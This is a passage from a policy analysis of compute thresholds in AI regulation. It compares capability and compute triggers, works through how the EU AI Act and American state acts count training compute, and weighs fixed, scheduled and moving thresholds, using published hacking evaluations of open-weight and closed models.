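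A capability trigger also discourages developers from looking for dangerous abilities. If the law applies only after tests reveal one, a company can stay outside it by testing less or by not investigating a worrying result. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this especially harmful because the public currently depends on developers for much of what it knows about these risks. A developer above a compute threshold is covered whether it tests or not, so the law can require tests without rewarding developers that avoid them. Ball and Ramakrishnan would consider extra duties for a model that clearly shows highly dangerous abilities, but would word such a trigger cautiously.

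Fixed tests can also go out of date quickly. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that o3-mini, a small OpenAI model released only a few months after the full-size o1, matched it in mathematics and coding. If a law had used o1's scores in those subjects to identify the most advanced models, it would soon have covered a small model too. As more models reached those scores, the legislature would have needed a harder test to distinguish the most advanced ones. Cohere's primer suggests ranking models on regularly updated benchmarks instead, but then a developer planning a training run would not know which tests its model would face.

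This kind of ageing matters less if the law targets a fixed danger. A model that can guide an untrained person through making a weapon is still dangerous when twenty other models can do the same, so a law about that ability could keep its test even after every leading model met its criteria. But the test would have to measure the ability itself, and Ball and Ramakrishnan stress that experts still disagree about how to measure dangerous properties and which results should cause concern.

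Heim and Koessler call the debate about whether capability thresholds are better than compute thresholds "misguided", because they see capability thresholds as a supplement. Arnold and Bernardo also recommend using compute to select models and capability tests to judge them. To catch dangerous models below the compute threshold, Transformer suggests also covering those with abilities similar to those of models above it, as some versions of SB 1047 did, but admits that this is "a bit of a fudge". The developer of a small model would have to work out which abilities count and how similar they must be, and might not know whether the model was covered until it had finished training.

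## How often a compute line puts models on the wrong side

A compute threshold misclassifies a model if the model is harmless but above the threshold, or dangerous but below it.

The share of models that a threshold classifies correctly is a poor measure of how well it works, because most models are small and harmless. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and that 15 of those and 35 harmless ones are above the threshold. The threshold classifies 960 models correctly, or 96 per cent, but a threshold so high that no model crossed it would classify 980 correctly. More useful measures are the share of dangerous models that the threshold misses, here a quarter, and the share of models above it that are harmless, here 70 per cent.

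Nobody can calculate those two shares for real models, because nobody has tested every model and experts disagree about which test results make a model dangerous. Hacking ability is a usable stand-in for danger because government testers have compared leading models on it, but a model that is poor at hacking could still be dangerous in other ways.

How often a compute threshold misclassifies models also depends on whether danger means a fixed level of ability, as the fixed amounts of harm in the American state acts imply, or closeness to the best models, as in the EU act's definition of high-impact capabilities. Suppose a small model can do this year what only the best model could do last year. If last year's best model was dangerous in the American sense, it is a mistake to leave the small one below the threshold. Under the EU's definition, leaving it out may be correct.

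### Weak links between compute and danger

In the first link of Heim and Koessler's chain, compute closely predicts loss only while developers use the same model design and training method, and they keep improving both. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that its new base model performs about as well as the older V4-Pro while using far fewer parameters on each token. These results come from DeepSeek's own tests, and a model with fewer parameters can still take as much compute to train if its developer uses more data.

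The error in estimating training compute from benchmark scores gives a rough measure of how loosely capability follows from loss. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, sometimes makes such estimates when a developer doesn't publish a model's compute. When Epoch tested the method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 per cent range of 1.1 to 5.0. Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 operations to train, but the estimate from its scores was 1.5 × 10^25, which would have wrongly put it above the EU's threshold.

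Two models can therefore have similar scores even if one took twice as much compute to train as the other. This difference in compute is probably larger across all models, since Epoch calibrated its method only on fairly efficient ones and left out models trained to reason at length.

Equally capable models can also pose different risks, depending on who controls them. The developer of a closed model can monitor and ban users. Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it in private, and the developer can't take it back. Price also affects risk. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports that a long hacking test cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at advertised prices.

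### Open-weight models under 10^25

Developers of open-weight models often publish parameter and training-token counts, the two figures needed to estimate training compute at the usual six operations per parameter per token. Three technical reports from Chinese developers give both: Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025), Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University's *GLM-5* (2026), and DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The estimates count only active parameters, those a model uses on each token.

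| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 25% |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 30% |
| GLM-5 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 97% |

All four are below 10^25. Another 3 per cent of compute would take DeepSeek-V4-Pro over that line, and training after the main run can add more than that, so its status depends on what officials count. A recital of the EU act, which Heim and Koessler quote, suggests counting that later training and the computation used to generate training data.

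Only rough compute estimates are possible for two newer models. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives 104 billion active parameters, so it would pass 10^25 after about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot had already trained Kimi K2 on nearly that many, so Kimi K3 is probably above 10^25, but it would need 160 trillion tokens to reach 10^26. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a model with 23 billion active parameters. Its developers rank it first or second among open-weight models on most tests of coding and multi-step tool use. It would need about 72 trillion tokens to reach 10^25, more than twice as many as DeepSeek used.

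In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 (a successor to GLM-5), with closed models. In its short tests, each model had five attempts at each of 70 tasks, which ranged from ones a data analyst might manage to ones requiring an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

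AISI also had the models attack simulated computer networks. One simulation requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI thinks it would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading model for hacking even when it came out. AISI gives these results less weight because it has few such networks.

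Overall, AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Later results are similar but slightly less favourable to open models. The Decoder reports that AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested Kimi K3 and found it better than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading American models. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on its own index of hacking ability.

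The training compute of the matching closed models is uncertain. Epoch estimates that Claude Opus 4, an earlier model in the same series as Opus 4.5, probably took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations, but calls this estimate speculative. If Opus 4.5 took a similar amount, DeepSeek-V4-Pro equalled it on the short tasks with a twentieth to a fifth of the compute. GLM-5.2's training figures may differ from GLM-5's. If it has the same number of active parameters, Zhipu would have had to train it on about 13 trillion more tokens than GLM-5 to pass 10^25 operations.

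These results are strong evidence that a threshold of 10^26 leaves out models whose hacking ability was close to that of the best models from only months earlier. They are weaker evidence that those models are dangerous in the sense of the state acts. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and completing some steps in a simulation falls far short of causing 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. But AISI did not tune its set-up to get the most out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

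### Ability that the training total leaves out

Three techniques help to explain how models with modest training totals do so well. One is distillation, or training one model to imitate another, which DeepSeek used to finish its V4 models. It first trained separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to combine their skills. The single model, called the student, writes an answer. At each token, the training process compares the probabilities that the student gave to the possible next tokens with the probabilities from a specialist, called the teacher. If p is the student's probability for a token and q is the teacher's, training reduces the sum over all possible tokens of

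p × log(p / q),

which is zero when student and teacher agree.

DeepSeek trained its specialists from its own base model, but a developer can also train a model on the output of another company's larger model. If the larger "teacher" took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and the "student" took 5 × 10^24, the student may have gained some of its ability from training that used forty times as much computation as its own. The EU recital would count the computation used to generate the student's training data, but that is much less than the computation used to train the teacher. A teacher with 200 billion active parameters can generate a trillion tokens with about 4 × 10^23 operations. New York's abandoned clause on distilled models would have covered some such students.

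However, a model distilled from another can match it on some tasks and fall short on others. The Decoder suggests that distillation may be why Kimi K3 trails so far behind on the hardest hacking tasks.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. DeepSeek's version compares each attempt with other attempts at the same problem. If four attempts score 1, 0, 0 and 1, their average is 0.5, so training makes the two above the average more likely and the two below it less likely. Zhipu trained GLM-5 with three rounds of reinforcement learning, first for reasoning, then for multi-step tasks with tools and finally for general use.

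The estimates in the table leave out reinforcement learning, which also takes computation because the model has to generate many attempts. If reinforcement learning took as much computation as the main training run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's total would be about 1.9 × 10^25, clearly above the EU's threshold but less than a fifth of the American states' threshold.

Longer thinking during use can also make up for some training. DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash, its smaller model, gets results comparable to V4-Pro's on reasoning tasks with a larger thinking budget, although it took only about a quarter of the training compute. Since V4-Flash uses about a quarter as many parameters on each token, it can generate nearly four times as many tokens with the same amount of computation. It still has less knowledge than V4-Pro and does worse on the hardest multi-step tasks.

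Longer thinking is also very cheap compared with training. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on its simulated networks. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at two operations per active parameter, that comes to about

2 × (4.9 × 10^10) × 10^8 ≈ 9.8 × 10^18 operations,

or a millionth of its training compute. Extra thinking has limits, though, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro did poorly on the simulated networks despite that allowance.

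### How fixed thresholds age

As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, what once took 10^26 operations takes

10^26 / g^t

after t years. The results are very sensitive to g:

| Yearly improvement | After one year | After two years | After three years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
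| 2.5 times | 4.0 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^24 | 30 months |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 15 months |

The lowest rate is close to what Moonshot has reported. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a newsletter analysis, Moonshot's data show that Kimi K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, released roughly a year earlier. The other two rates are assumptions that show how much the answer can vary. If efficiency triples every year, a developer could reproduce a 10^26 model after three years with less compute than Zhipu used for GLM-5. If efficiency grows sixfold every year, the developer would need less than a fifth of what DeepSeek used for V4-Flash.

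A single yearly rate is a simplification. Moonshot compared two of its own models, and the gain it found may not apply to other developers or to every ability. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, is closer to the larger model in its family in reasoning than in knowledge. Heim and Koessler accept that better methods weaken the link between a fixed amount of compute and risk, but they expect this to happen gradually.

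If models are dangerous once they reach a fixed level of ability, a fixed compute threshold becomes more under-inclusive each year, because better methods let more models reach that level without crossing the threshold. Better methods also reduce over-inclusion among new models just above the threshold, because those models become more capable. But if models are dangerous when they are close to the best ones, the threshold becomes more over-inclusive as the largest training runs grow, because new models just above it are further behind the best ones each year.

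### Older models above the threshold

A threshold of 10^25 operations covers Zhipu's GLM-4 but not its later model GLM-5. Epoch's list of models above the threshold includes GLM-4 at an estimated 1.2 × 10^25 operations, and the same kind of estimate puts GLM-5 at little more than half that. Zhipu reports that GLM-5 performs about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on a set of benchmarks, so it is far more capable than GLM-4.

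The list also includes GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25, Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B at 1.8 × 10^25 and Inflection-2, whose developer reported 1.0 × 10^25. These models date from 2023 and 2024 and are now far behind the best. They may still be harmful, but someone who wanted help with an attack could download a better model for free. In the EU, their providers could cite their weakness to try to rebut the presumption.

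These examples fill in the four groups for a threshold of 10^25, using Claude Opus 4.5's score on AISI's short tasks as the mark of strong hacking ability. Several of them rest on estimates.

| | Strong hacking ability | Weaker hacking ability |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 | Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, very probably; Kimi K3, probably | GPT-4, Inflection-2, Nemotron-4 340B |
| Below 10^25 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, unless later training counts; GLM-5.2, probably | Nearly all other models |

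Raising the threshold to 10^26 would correct the three mistakes in the top right cell, because it would no longer cover those old models. But it would then miss Kimi K3, and it would miss DeepSeek-V4-Pro no matter how officials counted its training compute. It might also miss some of the closed models, whose training compute isn't public.

### How many models cross

Epoch identified 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the newest from about the middle of 2025. It thought another 22 were probably below that line but could not rule them out. It has high-precision estimates for only nine of the 33 and calls ten others speculative, including three video generators that may not count as general-purpose models. Epoch estimated that only two models, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26 FLOP) and Claude Opus 4, were above 10^26.

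Two forecasts from spring 2025 projected rapid growth in the number of models above compute thresholds. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. Its cautious scenario had 10 models by 2027, and its aggressive one had 80. Epoch started with the size of the largest training run, estimated how other models' compute would compare with it, and multiplied by the number of notable models each year.

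Kumar and Manning, in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, instead started from the total compute used for AI. They assumed that it would grow about 4.1-fold a year, that 30 to 40 per cent would go to training models for release, and that developers would divide that share between large and small models much as they did from 2017 to 2023. Their 90 per cent ranges for the end of 2028 are 103 to 306 models above 10^25 and 45 to 148 above 10^26.

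Both forecasts may undercount models overall, because they rely on Epoch's database of notable ones. They may also overcount the models that a law covers. Kumar and Manning point out, for example, that the EU act doesn't apply to a model released only in China. The totals also depend on how officials count versions of a model. Epoch treats DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model, because DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3.

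Few developers publish their training compute, so it is hard to tell how accurate these forecasts have been, but one input can be checked. Kumar and Manning based their growth rate partly on an estimate that the computing power available for AI would increase 2.25-fold a year. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported growth of 2.6-fold in a year, based on chip sales. This suggests that the supply of computing power has at least kept up with the forecast, but it does not show how many large models developers have trained with it.

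If the forecasts are roughly right, the EU's threshold will cover many models that are far below the frontier. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year from Grok-3's total in February 2025, the largest run in early 2028 would take about 2.9 × 10^28 operations, nearly 3,000 times the threshold. Kumar and Manning also forecast how many models would come within a factor of ten of the largest run so far, and their median stays at 14 to 16 a year through 2028.

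### Stopping just short

A threshold can also change which models developers train. The closest well-studied parallel is French labour law, much of which applies only once a firm has 50 employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate what those laws cost.

Garicano and colleagues built on a model by the economist Robert Lucas in which better managers run larger firms. Without the laws, the number of firms should fall smoothly as size increases. With them, a manager who would otherwise employ 52 people may do better to stop at 49. The researchers used the difference between the actual pattern of firm sizes and the smooth one to estimate how much managers will give up to avoid the laws. They put the cost at the equivalent of a 2.3 per cent variable tax on labour. If a firm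 with 50 equally paid employees owed that on its whole wage bill, hiring the fiftieth would cost about 1.15 salaries on top of that person's own pay.

The harm to the economy depends on whether wages can fall. In an earlier version of their paper, which used data from 2002 to 2007, Garicano and colleagues estimated a loss of less than 1 per cent of GDP if wages could fall and more than 5 per cent if they could not. Workers lost most, and small firms gained.

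The same reasoning predicts that a developer whose ideal training run is slightly above a compute threshold may stop below it, while one that wants a run five times the threshold will not. A developer has little reason to stop early if crossing the threshold only means publishing a short report, but more if it means adopting expensive safeguards.

There is no good evidence yet that AI developers deliberately keep models just below the 10^25 threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training compute was 97 per cent of that figure, but it is one model, and a shortage of chips or a round number of tokens could explain this equally well. Epoch's list has six models with estimates from 1.0 to 1.2 × 10^25, so developers have not avoided training models just above the threshold. But most of those developers trained their models before the EU's duties took effect in August 2025, so they had less reason to stay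 below it.

A proper test would compare how many models fall just below and just above the threshold, before and after the duties began. Garicano and colleagues could run a similar test on French firms because they had data on every firm's size. Most AI developers don't publish their training compute, and estimates from benchmark scores are typically off by a factor of two. An error that large would hide a cluster of models at 95 per cent of the threshold.

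## What a developer can know before a training run

Outsiders who estimate a model's training compute can easily be wrong by a factor of two, but the developer chooses the number of parameters and the amount of data. If the planned run is far from a compute threshold, the developer can therefore tell before training whether the model will cross it. Near the threshold, the answer also depends on which operations the law counts, and it can change if the developer extends the run or officials revise the threshold.

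### One plan and three totals

Suppose a developer plans a language model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, the main training run, which developers call pre-training, takes

6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 operations,

or 90 per cent of the EU's threshold. The developer expects post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow, to take a tenth as much, or 0.9 × 10^24.

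It also plans to generate 1.5 trillion of its training tokens with an existing model of the same size. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter rather than six, so this synthetic data adds

2 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^12) = 0.3 × 10^24 operations.

| What the law counts | Total | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 9.0 × 10^24 | 90% |
| Pre-training and post-training | 9.9 × 10^24 | 99% |
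| Both, plus the generation of synthetic data | 1.02 × 10^25 | 102% |

The finished model is the same in all three rows, but it crosses the EU's threshold only in the last. The same thing happens at the American states' threshold with a plan for 300 billion parameters and 50 trillion tokens, if everything else is scaled in proportion. The three totals are then 9 × 10^25, 9.9 × 10^25 and 1.02 × 10^26.

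### What the European Union counts

Recital 111, an explanatory passage in the preamble of the EU AI Act, supports using the largest total for training compute. It includes the computation for all activities meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

More detailed instructions come from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). They don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Their general rule is to count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. The Commission thought a complete list infeasible because training methods vary so much and change so quickly, so it gave examples:

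| Computation used for | Does the provider have to count it? |
|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples it discards | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training other models whose parameters it builds into the new one | Yes |
| Training a "teacher" model for distillation | No |
| Training a separate model to score answers | No |
| Evaluations and safety tests | No |
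| Experiments that only teach the researchers something | No |

These details can affect whether the presumption applies to the planned model. If the developer keeps only a tenth of the synthetic text it generates, it must generate 15 trillion tokens to get 1.5 trillion, and total compute rises to about 1.29 × 10^25. If it puts its synthetic data online instead, the total falls to 9.9 × 10^24. The Commission leaves out public synthetic data because a developer may be unable to tell it apart from other public data. But as the guidelines are worded, a developer could apparently avoid the presumption by publishing a data set.

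The examples don't mention the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning. Generating them doesn't change any parameters, but the model then learns from them, so the general rule seems to cover them. The Commission's treatment of discarded synthetic data also suggests that a developer should count failed attempts.

The compute used to generate the attempts could matter as much as the synthetic data. If the developer's post-training figure of 0.9 × 10^24 covers only learning from the attempts, at six operations per parameter per token, then generating the same tokens at two operations per parameter adds 0.3 × 10^24. Even if the developer published all its synthetic data, its total could still be 1.02 × 10^25.

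Near the threshold, the EU's counting rule has some of the uncertainty of a standard. The 10^25 figure is exact, but the developer has to judge what "contributed" to the model's capabilities.

### An estimate within 30 per cent

Providers may estimate training compute by any method, and the guidelines describe two. One is the formula based on parameters and tokens. The other multiplies the number of chips, the number of seconds they run, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieve in practice.

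The second method is harder to use in advance. Suppose the developer books 10,000 chips for 24 days, each with a top speed of 989 trillion operations per second. If the chips average 50 per cent of that speed, they complete 1.03 × 10^25 operations. At 45 per cent, they complete 9.2 × 10^24. The developer may not know which percentage to expect until the run has started, but it knows how many parameters and tokens it has planned.

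The European Commission accepts an estimate if the provider's best judgement is that it is accurate to within 30 per cent. An estimate of 9 × 10^24 is therefore acceptable even if the true figure might be 1.17 × 10^25. Allowing for an error that large, a developer can be sure of staying under the 10^25 threshold only if its estimate is no more than about 7.7 × 10^24, and sure of exceeding it only if its estimate is above about 1.43 × 10^25. An acceptable estimate between those two figures can fall on the wrong side of the threshold, though many developers should be able to do better than 30 per cent, at least for pre-training.

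This margin applies to the estimate and does not change the threshold. A provider whose estimate is below 10^25 must keep monitoring its actual and expected compute so that it can notify the Commission if the total turns out higher.

### Whether post-training should count

Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training compute, which would put the planned model safely below the EU's threshold. They do so partly because they found that post-training added little compute. They also argue that scaling laws, the observed relationships between compute and performance, describe pre-training and give no basis for adding later stages to the total. Their third reason is that developers and their customers may fine-tune the same model many times, and recounting its compute for every version would burden them all.

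Officials would allow for post-training when choosing the threshold. They should look at what finished products such as ChatGPT can do, rather than what models can do straight after pre-training. They could also set the threshold about ten times lower, in case developers later find better ways to improve models of the same size.

Counting only pre-training would make planning easier, because a developer usually knows more about that stage than about later ones. But post-training can push a model near the threshold over it, so the claim that it makes little difference fails for such models. In the worked plan, leaving aside synthetic data, the total exceeds 10^25 once post-training compute is more than about 11 per cent of pre-training compute. The largest general-purpose case in the 2024 figures was already at 14 per cent.

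The spread of reinforcement learning may have made post-training much larger since then. Few developers publish how many operations it takes, so the growth is hard to measure. The effect on the planned model would depend on its share:

| Post-training as a share of pre-training | Total without synthetic data |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9.1 × 10^24 |
| 14% | 1.03 × 10^25 |
| 50% | 1.35 × 10^25 |
| 100% | 1.8 × 10^25 |

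If computation outside pre-training is still near 1 per cent of the pre-training amount, Heim and Koessler's rule leaves out almost none of the total. If it is near 100 per cent, a law that counted only pre-training would miss about half.

Such a law would also be easier to avoid. Suppose two developers each use 1.6 × 10^25 operations. One spends 1.5 × 10^25 on pre-training and the rest on post-training, while the other spends 0.9 × 10^25 on pre-training and 0.7 × 10^25 on post-training. If only pre-training counts, the first model is above the EU's threshold and the second is below it. Heim and Koessler's argument that compute is hard to game is much less convincing if a developer can move computation to a stage that doesn't count.

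Their point about scaling laws is stronger, but it doesn't clearly favour leaving post-training out. If post-training adds 1 per cent to the computation but improves the model as much as a fivefold increase in pre-training would, counting the extra 1 per cent still greatly understates the improvement. The better reason for counting post-training is that developers could otherwise avoid the threshold by shifting work from pre-training to post-training.

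### Models that other companies modify

The EU's guidelines partly address Heim and Koessler's worry about constant recounting. They normally treat a company that fine-tunes another company's model as the provider of a new model only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third as much compute as the original model did. For the planned model at 1.02 × 10^25 operations, that threshold is 3.4 × 10^24, far more than most fine-tuning uses. Above it, the law would presume that the modified model also had high-impact capabilities.

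A company modifying another developer's model may not know how much compute the original training used. If it can't estimate the figure and the original model is in the systemic-risk class, the limit for the modification is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For an original model that took 3 × 10^26 operations, this is 30 times lower than the 10^26 limit that would have applied if the original developer had disclosed its compute.

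The one-third test also leaves a gap below 10^25. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and another modifies it with 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, but the first company's model remains below 10^25. The second company normally doesn't become a provider because it used less than a third of the original compute. The Commission calls the test "indicative" and could treat an unusual case differently. That flexibility protects against such gaps but makes the test less predictable.

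California has no such fraction. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* says the act counts cumulative compute from initial training and later fine-tuning or modifications. Reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters, so its compute should count too. It is less clear whether generating synthetic data counts. If it doesn't, the larger version of the worked plan stays at 9.9 × 10^25, just below the state threshold.

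A small company that fine-tunes another developer's model probably doesn't become a frontier developer in California just because the combined training compute exceeds 10^26 operations. Under the act, that status depends on how much compute the company itself has used or intends to use.

### When the plan changes

Recital 112 of the EU act assumes that developers can tell before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold, because they plan large runs and allocate computing power in advance. The European Commission therefore expects them to estimate training compute before pre-training starts.

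But plans can change. Suppose the developer publishes its synthetic data and starts a project that should take 9.9 × 10^24 operations in total. Near the end of pre-training, the model is still improving steadily, so the developer adds 500 billion tokens. That takes another 0.3 × 10^24 operations and brings the total to 1.02 × 10^25.

The two-week notification period begins when the developer knows that the model will cross the threshold, which here probably means the day it decides to add the tokens. The heavier duties, such as assessing and reducing systemic risk, begin when the model crosses the threshold. By then the developer has completed most of the training without having to meet them. It can then start testing the model, but it can't go back and protect the earlier part of the run against theft.

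Even a developer that always meant to cross the threshold may be unsure when these duties begin. A run of 3 × 10^25 operations passes 10^25 a third of the way through. Under the guidelines, the provider's duties begin when its model meets the legal condition. But the guidelines also require risk assessment throughout the model's lifecycle, which they treat as beginning with pre-training, so a cautious developer would comply from the start of pre-training.

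It is also unclear whether training after release counts. The guidelines treat later work by the same provider as part of the same model's development and require the provider to monitor compute throughout. Recital 111, however, counts activities that improve a model "prior to deployment". A provider that releases a model at 9.9 × 10^24 operations and adds 0.2 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning six months later could argue that the later work doesn't count. The Commission's broad view of the lifecycle suggests that the Commission would disagree.

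In California, starting a training run that is meant to stop at 9.5 × 10^25 operations does not make a company a frontier developer. If the company later decides to continue to 1.1 × 10^26, it presumably becomes one when it makes that decision, even if the run has not yet reached 10^26.

### Arguing before the model exists

A developer that expects to cross 10^25 may also want to know early whether it can rebut the EU's presumption. The guidelines are more helpful on this than Article 52 alone. Under them, a provider can argue that its model will not match the most advanced ones and can submit forecast benchmark results as evidence, so it can make its case before it has a finished model to test.

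A provider can't easily predict whether the European Commission will accept its arguments against the presumption. Under its guidelines, the Commission will ask whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question, a word that appears in the Digital Markets Act but not in Article 52 of the AI Act. The guidelines aren't binding, so a provider could challenge this standard in court, but a ruling would probably come too late to help it plan the run.

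The Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, which helps a developer whose model used 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP. But the Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. A developer can calculate its own compute without knowing anything about its rivals, but it can't predict whether its rebuttal will succeed without guessing how advanced their models will be by then.

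If the Commission accepts the arguments, its decision may not be permanent. The provider has to notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. For example, if a model scores much higher than the provider had forecast, the Commission could put it back in the class.

### Who can change the number

The threshold itself can also change, because Article 51(3) of the EU act allows the Commission to amend it through a delegated act, a regulation that the Commission makes under powers granted by the main law. The Commission must do so in some cases, since under the article it "shall" amend the thresholds when necessary for them to reflect the state of the art.

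The EU AI Act mentions algorithmic improvements and increased hardware efficiency as possible reasons to change its training-compute threshold. Heim and Koessler think the inclusion of hardware efficiency may reflect a misunderstanding. More efficient hardware lets more developers afford a given amount of training compute, but it doesn't make the resulting model more dangerous. They see this wider access as a possible reason to raise the threshold, to spare smaller developers. Algorithmic improvements can be a reason to lower it.

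How the Commission would need to revise the threshold depends heavily on what the threshold is for. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year, the Commission would have had to raise it from 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26 between July 2024 and July 2026 to keep it at the same proportion of their compute. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, it would have had to lower the threshold to 1.1 × 10^24 over the same period to keep it at the same level of ability. Heim and Koessler favour reading the EU act's threshold as one that tracks the largest runs, because the act's definition of high-impact capabilities refers to the most advanced models. On that reading, a developer should expect the threshold to rise.

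As of December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have changed the 10^25 threshold or proposed changing it. The EU amended the act in July but left the duties for general-purpose models on their original schedule, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The Commission has changed a less important threshold, which its guidelines use to indicate whether a model is general-purpose at all. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes that this threshold rose tenfold, from 10^22 to 10^23 operations, between the draft and the final version. The Commission explained that its examples below 10^23 were research models from non-commercial groups and did not represent the models the act should cover. A company that relied on the draft when planning a run of 5 × 10^22 operations would have prepared for duties it probably didn't have.

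The Commission can also change how compute is counted by revising its guidelines, without adopting a delegated act. If it stopped counting the compute used to generate private synthetic data, the model in the worked plan would fall below 10^25 with no change to the threshold.

In California, the Department of Technology must complete its first assessment of the act's definitions by 1 January 2027. The department can only recommend changes, so developers should get some warning while the legislature considers them. A change in California would not automatically alter the acts in New York and Illinois. If only California raised its threshold to 10^27 operations, a model trained with 3 × 10^26 would still be a frontier model in New York and Illinois, but not in California.

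Revisions also weaken Kaplow's cost argument for rules, because each one repeats part of the cost of making the rule. Suppose each revision costs $2 million and judging one model individually costs $200,000. A revision then saves money only if it settles the status of more than ten models before the next revision. A standard has a similar problem, because past decisions about what counts as dangerous become less useful as models change.

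Developers can learn a new compute threshold in a minute, but replanning a training run designed around the old one is expensive. Heim and Koessler recommended that officials consider, at least every couple of months, whether to update the American threshold. Such frequent reviews need not disrupt planning if officials apply any change only to runs that begin after a stated date.

### Fixed, scheduled and moving thresholds

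A legislature can avoid some revisions by deciding in advance how the threshold will move. Suppose a developer plans a run of 3 × 10^25 operations from October 2027 to March 2028. If the threshold is fixed at 10^25, the developer knows that the run will cross it unless officials change the number.

A law with scheduled increases might set the threshold at 10^25 for 2026 and double it every January, to 2 × 10^25 in 2027 and 4 × 10^25 in 2028. The planned run is above the threshold when it starts but below it when it ends, so the law also has to state which date counts. If the starting date counts, the developer can know its status years ahead. But the legislature has to guess how fast AI will develop. Over five years, doubling the threshold every year raises it 32-fold, while quadrupling it every year raises it 1,024-fold. If the guess is bad, the legislature will have to amend the schedule,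 and developers will have relied on dates and thresholds that no longer apply.

Heim and Koessler describe a threshold that moves automatically with the leading models, for example by staying at a tenth of the compute used for the largest one. Another company's training run can then change whether the developer's planned run is above the threshold. If the largest run so far took 2 × 10^26 operations, the threshold is 2 × 10^25 and the planned run is above it. If a rival then finishes a run of 5 × 10^26, the threshold rises to 5 × 10^25 and the planned run is below it.

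Unless officials correct an earlier estimate, the threshold can only rise, because it is a tenth of the largest run so far. A developer that starts below it will therefore stay below it as long as it keeps to its plan. But the developer may not know where the threshold is, because leading developers often keep their training compute secret. Officials could publish the threshold, but anyone could then multiply it by ten to find the leader's compute. They could instead round it and announce it each January for all runs starting that year. This would give developers as much certainty as a schedule for that year, but none about the next.

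| Threshold | What the developer knows before training | What can upset its plans |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | Its status under the current law | A revision in either direction |
| Scheduled increase | Its status for each date on the schedule | An amendment if the schedule proves wrong |
| A tenth of the largest run | Its current status, if officials publish the number | A rival's larger run, though only by taking the developer out of the class |
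| The same, fixed each January | Its status for runs starting that year | The next announcement, if the run starts late |

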